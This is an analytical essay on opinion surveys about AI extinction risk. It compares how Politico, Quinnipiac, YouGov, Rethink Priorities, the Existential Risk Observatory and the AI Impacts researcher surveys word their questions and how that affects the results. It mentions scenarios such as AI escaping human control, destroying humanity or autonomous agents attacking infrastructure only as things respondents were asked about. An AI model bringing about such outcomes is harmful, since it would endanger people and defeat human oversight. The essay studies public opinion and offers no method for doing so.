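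On 13–15 September, the London polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico*, asking how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the share of respondents who chose each of the three highest answers, and Landymore gave a combined figure for the lowest two. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll published the results of its own question about concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

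| *Politico*: risk that AI destroys humanity | Share | Quinnipiac: concern about human survival | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | Very concerned | 38% |
| Significant | 20% | Somewhat concerned | 35% |
| Moderate | 26% | Not so concerned | 14% |
| Very small or none | 22% | Not concerned at all | 11% |
| None of these | 15% | None of these | 2% |

The results are usually summarized as 63% of Americans seeing at least a moderate risk and 73% being concerned. Both figures become 74% if people who gave none of the listed answers are left out. Quinnipiac interviews people by phone, where few volunteer that they have no opinion, whereas "don't know" is easy to click on a screen. The exact match is partly luck, because "moderate risk" and "somewhat concerned" don't mean the same thing, but it shows that much of a ten-point gap can come from people who don't take a side.

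Quinnipiac's question is also easier to say yes to than YouGov's. "Could potentially threaten" human survival is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of the human race", partly because a threat can fail. In YouGov's September figures, even among liberals, 61% were concerned, compared with 73% of all adults in Quinnipiac's poll. Both pollsters asked about concern, so the difference between concern and likelihood can't explain this gap. The weaker claim probably explains much of it, along with the fact that few people answer "no opinion" by phone.

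Neither *Politico* nor Quinnipiac specified how AI would bring about the disaster. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The 73% is therefore not a measure of how many Americans fear that AI will turn against people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that fear, reporting that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though harming people is far less severe than ending humanity.

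The wording also affects how divided the parties appear. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to say "almost certain". The gap was much wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Those risks could include job losses and fake videos, so the parties may disagree more about AI's everyday harms than about whether it could destroy humanity.

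### One set of answers, several headlines

The *Politico* results can support very different headlines, depending on which answers the writer adds together:

| Answers counted | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
| Anything except "very small" or "none" | 78% |

It would be fair to summarize this poll as either "One in six Americans think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity" or "Most Americans do not see a significant risk of AI destroying humanity." The 78% figure is weaker because it includes the 15% who gave none of the listed answers, though a careless writer could describe it as the share who "refuse to rule out" extinction.

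Most coverage used the 63% figure, which both Landymore and The Express Tribune rounded up to "about two-thirds". The Express Tribune's headline accurately said that a majority "see risk". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described these risk ratings as fear, and Landymore's headline described them as terror. The "terrified" majority includes people who rated the risk "moderate", and without them it would not be a majority.

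Converting these percentages into a probability of extinction takes guesswork. Suppose "almost certain" means a 95% chance, "significant" 60%, "moderate" 30%, and "very small" or "none" 1%. Among the people who gave one of those answers, the median estimate would be 30% and the mean about 43%. If "significant" instead means 20% and "moderate" 5%, the median drops to 5% and the mean to about 25%.

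The median depends entirely on what people mean by "moderate". It could be even lower, because "risk" is ambiguous in the same way as "concern", and someone might call a 1% chance of extinction a moderate risk because so much is at stake. The mean is harder to lower, since the "almost certain" group alone adds 19 points. If those people mean what they say, part of the public disagrees with the superforecasters, who typically put the chance below 1%, and rewording the question won't change that.

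### How much the worry weighs

It is hard to tell from a single question whether people who say extinction from AI is likely mean it. In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought it was likely, while 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Only about 2% of voters did both, and the other 25% who thought extinction was likely left AI out of their top two.

One explanation is that many people have no settled belief about extinction and decide on the spot, in which case their answers are a poor guide to how they will vote. YouGov's April 2023 results count somewhat against that, because the total stayed at 46% after the questions around it changed. A place in the top two is also a demanding test, because a voter could sincerely expect AI to destroy humanity in a hundred years and still care more this year about rent and medical bills. The phrase "don't care" in the title of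 Jain's piece is therefore too strong.

When the *Politico* poll asked what to do about AI, 48% said it is already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause.

The answer options affect these results too. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who chose a pause in the *Politico* poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if that had been an option.

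## Surveys that ask people to name extinction risks unprompted

The polls in the previous section all mentioned AI before asking people how worried they were about it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of threats to human survival, asks a more open question. Since December 2022, it has asked Americans to list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The share naming AI rose from 7% in the first survey to 24% by December 2025 and 34% in summer 2026.

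### How solid is the rise?

The Observatory recruits about 300 American adults for each survey through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. It treats respondents as aware of the risk if they name AI in any of their three answers. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't, so someone who writes "technology" while thinking of a rogue superintelligence is counted as unaware.

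A sample of 300 is small. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a result of 24% from 300 respondents, the margin of error is 4.8 percentage points, so the true figure in December 2025 could easily have been from 19% to 29%.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.4 points |
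| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 points |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 points |

(The margin for April 2023 is based on the 350 people that the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed that month.)

The step from 12% to 15% may be noise, because it is well within the margin of error for a difference between two surveys, here about 5 points. The other three steps are larger than sampling error would normally produce, though the first of them is only just large enough. The Observatory also suggests, more speculatively, that awareness is now rising faster than in the previous two years. It rose ten points in roughly eight months, after rising nine points in twenty months, but with samples this small the difference in speed could be due to chance.

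These margins also assume a random sample, but Prolific's users are volunteers. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's first study warned that these volunteers are more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. The Observatory calls its method rough. Some participants don't take the questions seriously, and it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The trend is more informative, as long as the same kind of people keep signing up.

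### Britain, with and without a list

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain a similar question between 31 July and 2 August 2024, and only 9% named AI. The survey also recruited through Prolific, but it weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, past vote and other traits.

YouGov (2023) asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 17% picked "robots/artificial intelligence", up from 7% in February 2022 and 5% in 2016.

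| Cause of extinction | Open question, 2024 | YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or similar weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people filled all three spaces in the open question, while YouGov's respondents picked about two causes on average from a list. The extra answers should make every cause's share higher in the open question, and most were higher. But AI's share was only about half as large as in YouGov's poll, which suggests that seeing AI on a list makes people considerably more likely to choose it.

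The nuclear figure also fell, but probably because Rethink Priorities put answers that just said "war" in a separate category. When the researchers merged the two categories, 75% of Britons had named some kind of war or weapon of mass destruction, which put war ahead of climate change. The results of an open question therefore also depend on a set of categories, which the researchers choose after people have answered.

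Rethink Priorities says AI's share may be low because people don't think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, or because they do but worry about looking silly. Its April 2023 survey of Americans had tried to detect such embarrassment by asking people what others believe. About 9% said AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, while the median guess for how many Americans would say so was 13%. The gap may mean that embarrassment keeps a few people from admitting this view, or that people overestimate how worried others are.

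In the United States, by contrast, more people named AI unprompted than picked it from a list. When YouGov gave 1,128 Americans its list in August 2025, 16% picked AI, compared with the 24% who named it unprompted four months later. YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) found that 12% picked AI in September, after ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, but the drop from August is about the size of the sampling error.

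The number of answers per person could explain this reversal. The August respondents gave 2.1 causes each on average. If they had each given three, with the extra ones in the same proportions, AI's share would have been about 23%. But the same adjustment widens the British gap, because it raises the 17% to about 25%.

The Observatory's samples or coding may also produce higher figures. According to *Polls and surveys*, a summary by the campaign group PauseAI, the Observatory found 19% awareness in the Netherlands and the UK, about twice Rethink Priorities' British figure. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The questions also differed in wording, with the Observatory asking what "could potentially" cause extinction and Rethink Priorities asking what would be "most likely" to.

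### Three places on the list

Whether people name AI also depends on what else they fear. In the August 2025 list, 56% of Democrats picked climate change and 12% picked AI. Among Republicans, 12% picked climate change and 18% picked AI. In Britain, voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities suggests this may be because fewer of them used one of their limited answers on climate change.

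These gaps are small, but they are the reverse of the one on YouGov's concern question in September 2026, when liberals were more worried than conservatives. Opinion may have changed in the year between the two American polls. Liberals could also worry more about AI than conservatives do and still name it less often, because they worry even more about something else. This makes it hard to say whether Prolific's liberal users push the Observatory's figure up or down.

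A reader objected that people who know about AI risk might leave it out because they rank other threats higher. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that few people have three other serious worries about extinction. Most people in the British survey gave three answers, which counts against this reply, but someone who writes "asteroid" to fill the last space may not be seriously worried about asteroids.

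### What each format measures

In spring 2023, several surveys asked Americans about AI and extinction within about two months of each other:

| What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Pick the single most likely cause from a short list (Rethink Priorities, April) | 4% picked AI |
| Name three possible causes (Existential Risk Observatory, April) | 12% named AI |
| Say how likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years (Rethink Priorities, April) | 22% said at least moderately likely |
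| Say how concerned they are that AI will end the human race (YouGov, April) | 46% were concerned |
| Give the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 (Rethink Priorities, June) | Half said about 15% or more |

The open question measures only whether AI is among the top three risks that come to mind. A list removes the need to remember AI, but it still measures how AI ranks against other risks. People who think extinction is practically impossible can still pick AI as the least far-fetched cause, and people who are terrified of AI can leave it out because nuclear war seems worse.

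Only the last question asks how large the risk is. Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults this question. The most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people said there was no chance. The median was 15%, but a long tail of high answers pulled the mean up to 26%.

### Giving AI 15% without naming it

Someone who gives nuclear war a 20% chance of causing extinction, climate change 18%, a pandemic 16% and AI 15% would leave AI out of their top three. A survey that asks for only three risks would count this person as unaware of AI risk.

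But such a person would have to put the total chance of extinction at 60% or more. If they rank three causes above AI, they must give each of those at least a 15% chance too, and the four chances add up because humanity can only go extinct once.

In spring 2023, about half of Americans gave AI 15% or more, while only about 12% named it unprompted as an extinction risk. If the two samples are comparable, at least 38% would have given AI 15% or more without naming it. It's unlikely that so many people thought humanity would probably go extinct within a century. In Britain that year, only about one person in ten told YouGov that an extinction event was likely in their lifetime.

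More likely, many people hadn't thought of AI until the question mentioned it. Similarly, Tversky and Koehler's support theory predicts that people give little weight to causes nobody has mentioned.

The Observatory's first study asked the same people to name extinction risks and to estimate the risk from AI. Before they saw any news about AI, 500 American and Dutch participants put the chance that AI causes extinction within a century at 13.5% on average, though only 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch had named AI. Even if everyone who named it had put the chance at 100%, the rest would have averaged at least 3%. If those who named it averaged a more plausible 40%, the rest averaged about 10%. So people who leave AI out of their three answers don't necessarily think the risk is zero.

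People who don't name AI as an extinction risk may still want the government to prepare for it. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 64% of Britons wanted contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, nearly four times as many as had picked AI from the survey's list. So even if few people name AI unprompted, many may still call it a risk when asked about it directly.

The share of people who name AI unprompted can also exceed the share who think it likely to cause extinction, because the Observatory asks for three possible causes even from people who consider all of them unlikely. In the poll that Jain reported, 27% of American voters called extinction from AI likely, while 34% of respondents named AI to the Observatory in summer 2026, though the samples differ.

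### Invented numbers or recent headlines?

One objection to prompted questions is that people make up their answers on the spot. The Observatory saw signs of this when it asked for probabilities. Many participants would "just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI.

Rethink Priorities' two American surveys in 2023 also suggest that the answer options affect how likely people say extinction from AI is. In April, it estimated that 66% of Americans would call it "not at all likely". In June, when it asked for a percentage, only 13% gave zero and half gave 15% or more.

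But that comparison exaggerates the problem. The April survey asked about the next 10 and 50 years, and the June one asked about the period to 2100. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could also answer "not at all likely." The June survey included a statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Reading it may have raised people's estimates.

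The corresponding objection to open questions is that they measure what has been in the news. The Observatory's experiments are good evidence for this. In its first study, participants answered the open question, read an article or watched a video about AI risk, and answered again. On average, 40% of them then named AI for the first time or ranked it higher. Their mean probability of extinction rose much less, from 13.5% to 20.3%. Someone who has just watched a video about AI destroying humanity will probably write "AI" whether or not they found it convincing.

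News events can also affect answers when a survey provides a list of risks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Britons who picked nuclear war from YouGov's list rose from 43% to 61% within weeks, while the shares for other causes barely changed.

But news can be a good reason to change one's mind. The invasion gave people a real reason to worry more about nuclear war, and 55% still picked nuclear war in 2023. The share of people naming AI unprompted didn't fall back after the burst of attention that followed ChatGPT's release either, and was no lower in April 2024 than a year earlier. That share seems to reflect more than the week's headlines, though the jump to 34% is too recent to judge. The Observatory thinks the jump may have been caused by faster progress in AI and the heavy media coverage during what it calls the "rogue AI summer".

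The Observatory designed the open question to track public attention, and the news objection is less damaging for that use. The problem of invented answers is more serious for the 15% median, because the probability question is meant to measure how big people think the risk is. Interviewing the same people again a few months later, as Annenberg did with its questions about AI's effects, would help show how much of either result lasts.

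## Polls that offer a list of things a superintelligence might do

Some polls describe several possible futures, such as AI escaping human control or helping to cure cancer. They either make people choose one future or let them rate each one separately, and the two formats can produce very different results. In Yahoo/YouGov (2025), where people rated each future separately, 61% of Americans called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 53% called it likely that AI will destroy humanity. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of people called both likely, which a poll that made them choose one future would not have shown.

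### A menu with three answers

A very simple list might have three answers: a superintelligence will destroy humanity, leave humans alone, or be aligned with them. No major pollster seems to have used exactly these answers, but they would suit a quick reader poll on Manifold or X, which has long allowed at most four answers per poll.

The answers can overlap even if hostile, indifferent and friendly cover every case. "Destroy" and "leave alone" describe what the AI does, while "aligned" describes its goals. An aligned superintelligence might leave humans alone because humans want that, and a voter who expects this could reasonably choose "leave alone" or "aligned".

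The list also leaves out at least three futures. In one, nobody ever builds a superintelligence. In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, and 25% of the 80 who replied chose "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. A list without that option would have given a quarter of them no answer that matched their view. AI has advanced so much since then that the survey is no guide to what experts think now.

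The list also omits a future in which people keep the superintelligence under control, so that it follows orders whatever its own goals are. That could turn out well or badly, depending on who gives the orders. If a government or company used an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else, the AI would be aligned with a few people but disastrous for the rest, and the phrase "aligned with them" doesn't specify which humans it means.

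Finally, humans might survive but lose all power over their future. People would disagree about whether that counts as being left alone or as the end of humanity in any sense that matters. A question's rules can settle this. For example, Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* counts any world that contains both a superintelligence and living humans as "Benign superintelligence", however those humans are treated.

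### What happens when answers disappear

An invented example shows how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose 100 people each have one future they consider most likely, and a poll offers six answers. To keep the example small, the only answer in which humans control the AI is a bad one, where some people use it against others. The pollster then removes three answers, one at a time.

One possibility is that the people who lose their answer spread themselves over the remaining answers in proportion to how popular those already are:

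| Most likely future | Six answers | Five | Four | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a superintelligence | 30% | – | – | – |
| Some people use it against others | 20% | 29% | – | – |
| Humans survive without power | 10% | 14% | 20% | – |
| It is aligned with humans | 20% | 29% | 40% | 50% |
| It destroys humanity | 12% | 17% | 24% | 30% |
| It leaves humans alone | 8% | 11% | 16% | 20% |

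If a poll drops their answer, people might instead all move to the remaining answer closest to their view. Those who expect nobody to build a superintelligence might choose "leaves humans alone", because in both cases AI does nothing to them. Those who expect some people to use it against others might choose "survive without power". If the poll drops that answer too, they might choose "destroys humanity", the only bad future left.

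| Most likely future | Six answers | Five | Four | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds a superintelligence | 30% | – | – | – |
| Some people use it against others | 20% | 20% | – | – |
| Humans survive without power | 10% | 10% | 30% | – |
| It is aligned with humans | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It destroys humanity | 12% | 12% | 12% | 42% |
| It leaves humans alone | 8% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

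With three answers left, half the crowd chooses an aligned superintelligence under the first rule. Under the second rule, "destroys humanity" is the most popular answer, even though only 12 of the 100 people thought it was the most likely future.

The second rule also depends on what people mean by "closest". If the 30 people who lose "survive without power" care more about the word "survive", they might choose "leaves humans alone" instead. That answer would then get 68%, and destruction would stay at 12%.

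The more realistic rule probably depends on whether people can skip the question. People can scroll past a reader poll, so it is plausible that everyone whose answer isn't listed doesn't vote. The shares among the remaining voters are then exactly those in the first table. Most people on a paid survey panel will choose something, so the second rule is probably more realistic there.

The two Australian polls on AI's benefits and risks support the same conclusion. Under the proportional rule, removing the "unsure" option should have given about 42% for benefits and 58% for risks, but the poll without that option found 34% and 64%. This is only rough evidence because different organisations ran the two polls.

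A "something else" option would help, as long as people can see it. Asking "If someone builds a superintelligence, what will it do?" would be fairer to people who doubt that one will ever exist, because they could answer without giving up that view. Asking for probabilities would let people divide their belief among several futures, though partition dependence would pull their estimates towards equal shares.

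### How a superintelligence would treat people

A pollster can ask how the AI would behave overall instead of listing possible futures. In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 British adults how an AI superintelligence, "more intellectually capable than even the smartest human beings", would treat people. 42% expected it to treat them poorly and 15% expected it to treat them well (*How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well?*).

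The other 43% gave neither answer, and YouGov's article doesn't separate people with a middling view from those who didn't know. Leaving this group out raises the share who said "poorly" from 42% to 74%.

"Poorly" also covers much more than "destroy humanity". It fits a superintelligence that kills everyone, rules people harshly or merely neglects them. Someone who expects it to leave humans alone might not choose "well" or "poorly". So the 42% doesn't measure how many Britons expected extinction, or even a catastrophe.

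YouGov also asked how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human being. Half expected people to treat it poorly, and 15% expected them to treat it well. Britons were therefore at least as pessimistic about humans mistreating AI as about AI mistreating humans. YouGov suggests that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* may have influenced the answers about superintelligence. Another possible explanation, given the answers about how people would treat AI, is that many people expect the powerful to treat the weak badly.

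The same survey suggests that fear of mistreatment is not the only reason people are uncomfortable with superintelligence. YouGov's *But not too intelligent* reports that 60% of Britons were not comfortable with the idea of an AI more intelligent than the average human, and 26% were comfortable. At least 18% were therefore uncomfortable but did not say that a superintelligence would treat people poorly. They may have worried about jobs or misuse, or disliked not knowing what it would do.

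These results are now three years old, so they are more useful as a lesson in wording than as a measure of British opinion.

### What people want is a separate question

The physicist Max Tegmark offered readers a much longer list in a survey accompanying his book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked them which of 12 futures they would prefer. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the answers of the first 14,866 people.

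The 12 futures cover most of the outcomes missing from the three-answer list. In "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth. In "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive. In "1984", a surveillance state stops anyone from building a superintelligence. The survey asked separately who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, so people could answer that question whichever future they preferred.

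But a long list of options can split the vote. Several of the 12 futures are versions of a good life alongside superintelligent AI, so a different kind of future could come first even if most people wanted some version of that life.

This survey received about seven times as many answers as YouGov's, but it was an opt-in reader poll, so its size doesn't make it representative. Many people probably took part because they were interested in the book or in AI.

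Even with a perfect sample, Tegmark's results wouldn't be comparable with YouGov's, because he asked what people want and YouGov asked what they expect. Someone might want an aligned superintelligence and still think the one that gets built will probably treat people badly.

### Five predictions, rated one by one

The Yahoo/YouGov survey asked 1,770 American adults in October 2025 how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". For each prediction, they could choose "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" or "not likely at all".

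| Prediction about AI | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
| Will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| Will help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| Will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
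| Will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

(Some totals differ by a point from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

The "likely" totals add up to 301%, so the average person called three of the five predictions likely. Some combinations are reasonable. For example, at least 13% thought it likely both that AI will help solve problems such as cancer and that it will destroy humanity, and it could do one before the other. If the poll had allowed only one answer, these people could not have reported both beliefs.

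Other combinations are harder to defend. At least 24% called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence and also likely that it will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. Both could technically be true, because millions of AI systems with roughly human intelligence might be impossible to control. AI could also destroy humanity without being smarter than people, for example by helping someone create a deadly virus. But it seems unlikely that a quarter of Americans had such scenarios in mind.

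A simpler explanation is that people may call something "somewhat likely" even if they give it less than a 50% chance. Someone might give a 40% chance to AI never surpassing human intelligence and a 40% chance to it getting out of control, and call both somewhat likely. The results fit this explanation, because the conflict disappears if only "very likely" answers count. Their shares are 22% and 25%, so it's possible that nobody chose "very likely" for both predictions.

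People also had no "not sure" option when rating the five predictions, although they had one on the previous question, about AI's overall effect on humanity. On that question, 10% expected a mostly positive effect, 47% a mostly negative one and 29% an equal mix, while 13% weren't sure. People who were unsure may have seen "somewhat likely" as the safest rating for the predictions. If they all chose it for all five, they would account for 13 of the 14 percentage points of people who must have rated it likely both that AI will destroy humanity and that it will never surpass human intelligence. Agreement bias could have raised the totals further.

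That would also explain why the five totals are so similar, ranging only from 53% to 64%, even though the predictions include a cure for cancer and the destruction of humanity. People did distinguish between them somewhat, since destruction had the lowest total and the largest share saying "not likely at all", at 14%. But much of each total probably comes from the format, so the 53% doesn't show that a majority expect AI to destroy humanity.

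Comparing the last two questions supports this caution. The share who called the destruction of humanity likely was six points larger than the share who expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% of Americans gave the first answer without giving the second. Their answers make more sense if they saw destruction as a real possibility, or were unsure and had to pick something, than if they believed it would probably happen.

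*The Argument* also asked voters about likelihood in its 2026 poll, and only 27% called human extinction from AI likely, about half as many. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because "destroy humanity" can also mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of what makes people human. The different samples and dates may also matter. But a gap this large is another reason not to rely much on the 53% figure.

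Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* counted a chance of at least 61% as "likely". Two-thirds of American adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. This is a much higher bar for "likely" but a much lower one for harm. The answer is also conditional, so someone who is confident that there will be good safeguards could agree and still be optimistic.

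The same survey, which the Institute published in October 2025, found that 49% of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey from the same month, only 39% thought it unlikely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Together, the results suggest that more Americans expected superhuman AI within five years than expected it at any time. The samples differ, and people may have understood "superhuman" differently, but asking *when* something will arrive probably also encourages people to assume that it will.

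### Dangerous people or dangerous machines?

All three answers on the simple menu describe what the superintelligence itself will do, so none covers harm done by people using AI. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 survey, more Americans worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%).

The 33% leaves out some people who fear autonomous AI. Someone terrified of both dangers, but slightly more afraid of people, would be among the 52%. That may be why the figure is so much lower than the 63% who told Yahoo/YouGov that AI was likely to become uncontrollable. The question also doesn't measure how worried people are, because someone who barely worries about either danger can still say which is worse.

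Only 2% of Americans volunteered that AI would do no harm to humanity, and 12% gave no opinion. But in the same poll, 25% said they were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that future AI could threaten human survival. So at least 10% must have picked one of the two dangers despite having little or no concern about human survival. Some of them may have been thinking of lesser harms, such as fraud. Others might have chosen "no harm" if the interviewer had read it out as an option.

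Some disasters would also fit both answers. If a criminal told a team of AI agents to attack a hospital's computers, and the agents went on to attack a whole country's power grid, the criminal and the agents would both have caused the damage. A poll could allow for this by asking about each danger separately, as Yahoo/YouGov did with its predictions, and then asking which is more serious. The separate answers would show how many people fear both.

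## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents divide 100% probability among five possible outcomes instead of picking one, so someone who expects a good future can also report a small chance of a terrible one. In 2023, the median researcher gave 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

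The published results all date from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show what researchers think now. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in *FAQ* (2025) that the 2024 results were "coming soon". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a market on the next median, and its creator extended the deadline in March 2026 because the results still weren't out.

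### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 results. A peer-reviewed version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) also covers 2022. In both surveys, researchers had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. The definition was stricter than in the 2018 survey of the American public, because machines had to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

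Researchers then gave a probability to each kind of long-run impact on humanity. In 2023, the medians in academia and industry were similar:

| Impact on humanity | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 13% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 5% |

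(These don't add up to 100% because each median is the middle answer for its own outcome.)

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Answers to the five-outcome question | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% |
| Gave "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

The 2016 survey was smaller and had a somewhat higher response rate. Its median for "extremely bad" was also 5%, but its median for "extremely good" was 20%, twice as high as in the later surveys.

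The answer options are almost the same as those in the 2018 public survey, where 12% of Americans chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". That 12% is a share of people, so it isn't comparable with the average probability of 9% that researchers gave this outcome. With five outcomes, a person's most likely one must have a probability of at least 20%, and only about one researcher in ten gave "extremely bad" 25% or more. So if the researchers had been asked to choose one answer, probably not many more than one in ten would have chosen it. But 58% gave it at least 5%, and a poll that allowed only one answer would have missed most of that worry.

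Many optimistic researchers were also worried. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, which fits Pew's finding that AI experts are more positive than the public. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This overlap isn't visible in the results of simpler questions, such as those in a 2023 Generation Lab survey of 216 computer science professors, cited by Grace and colleagues, in which 72% were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% were pessimistic.

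### Why the mean fell and the median didn't

The mean can fall while the median stays the same if it is mainly the highest answers that come down. This invented example, with 100 researchers in each year, roughly reproduces the published figures:

| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 people | 42 people |
| 5% | 12 people | 20 people |
| 10% | 28 people | 28 people |
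| 50% | 20 people | 10 people |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 13.8% | 9.2% |

The only difference is that ten people switched from 50%, eight to 5% and two to 1%. This lowers the mean by almost five points, but the median is still 5%.

It's less clear that researchers really became less worried. AI Impacts also asked some of them directly for the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and the mean answer went from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023. Only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points. The true average could have fallen slightly, but probably not by five points.

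Dropouts may explain part of the fall in the mean between 2022 and 2023. Only 76% of respondents answered the five-outcome question in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023. If those who left early in 2022 were mostly people who found the topic far-fetched, the mean was too high without them. But even if all of them would have answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been about 10.6%, so dropouts can account for at most about two-thirds of the fall.

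### Is 5% just a habit?

The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, despite major progress in AI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The median may have stayed the same because people write 5% when they mean something like "unlikely, but worth taking seriously". An automated trading account argued this in the comments on the Manifold market, calling 5% a "small but non-negligible" placeholder.

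The 2023 results fit this explanation fairly well. In that survey, 58% of researchers gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about 20% gave something from 5% up to just under 10%, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5%. The median falls in this group, so it would have stayed at 5% until about 12 in every 100 researchers moved from 5% to 10%, and then it would have doubled. The 2022 median was also 5%, but 48% of researchers gave at least 10% that year, so two or three in every 100 moving to 10% would have been enough to double it.

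A stronger version of the objection is that people who write 5% mean a tiny chance, such as one in a million. Grace replies that someone with that view who wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1. It would also be strange if 5% meant almost nothing when many others wrote 10% or 50%.

Researchers sometimes give lower figures. In a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability given to "extremely bad" was 2%. So habit probably makes the median slow to change, but the median is still meaningful. The mean and the share of respondents giving at least 10% are better for tracking changes in opinion.

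### Three ways to ask about extinction

Later in the survey, each researcher saw one of three questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit. These are the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues:

| Cause and time limit | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
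|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the probability given for the control question should be no higher than for the general one. Its mean was three points higher. Sampling error would not normally produce a gap that large, and the 2022 survey had a similar one. Tversky and Koehler's support theory predicts this mistake.

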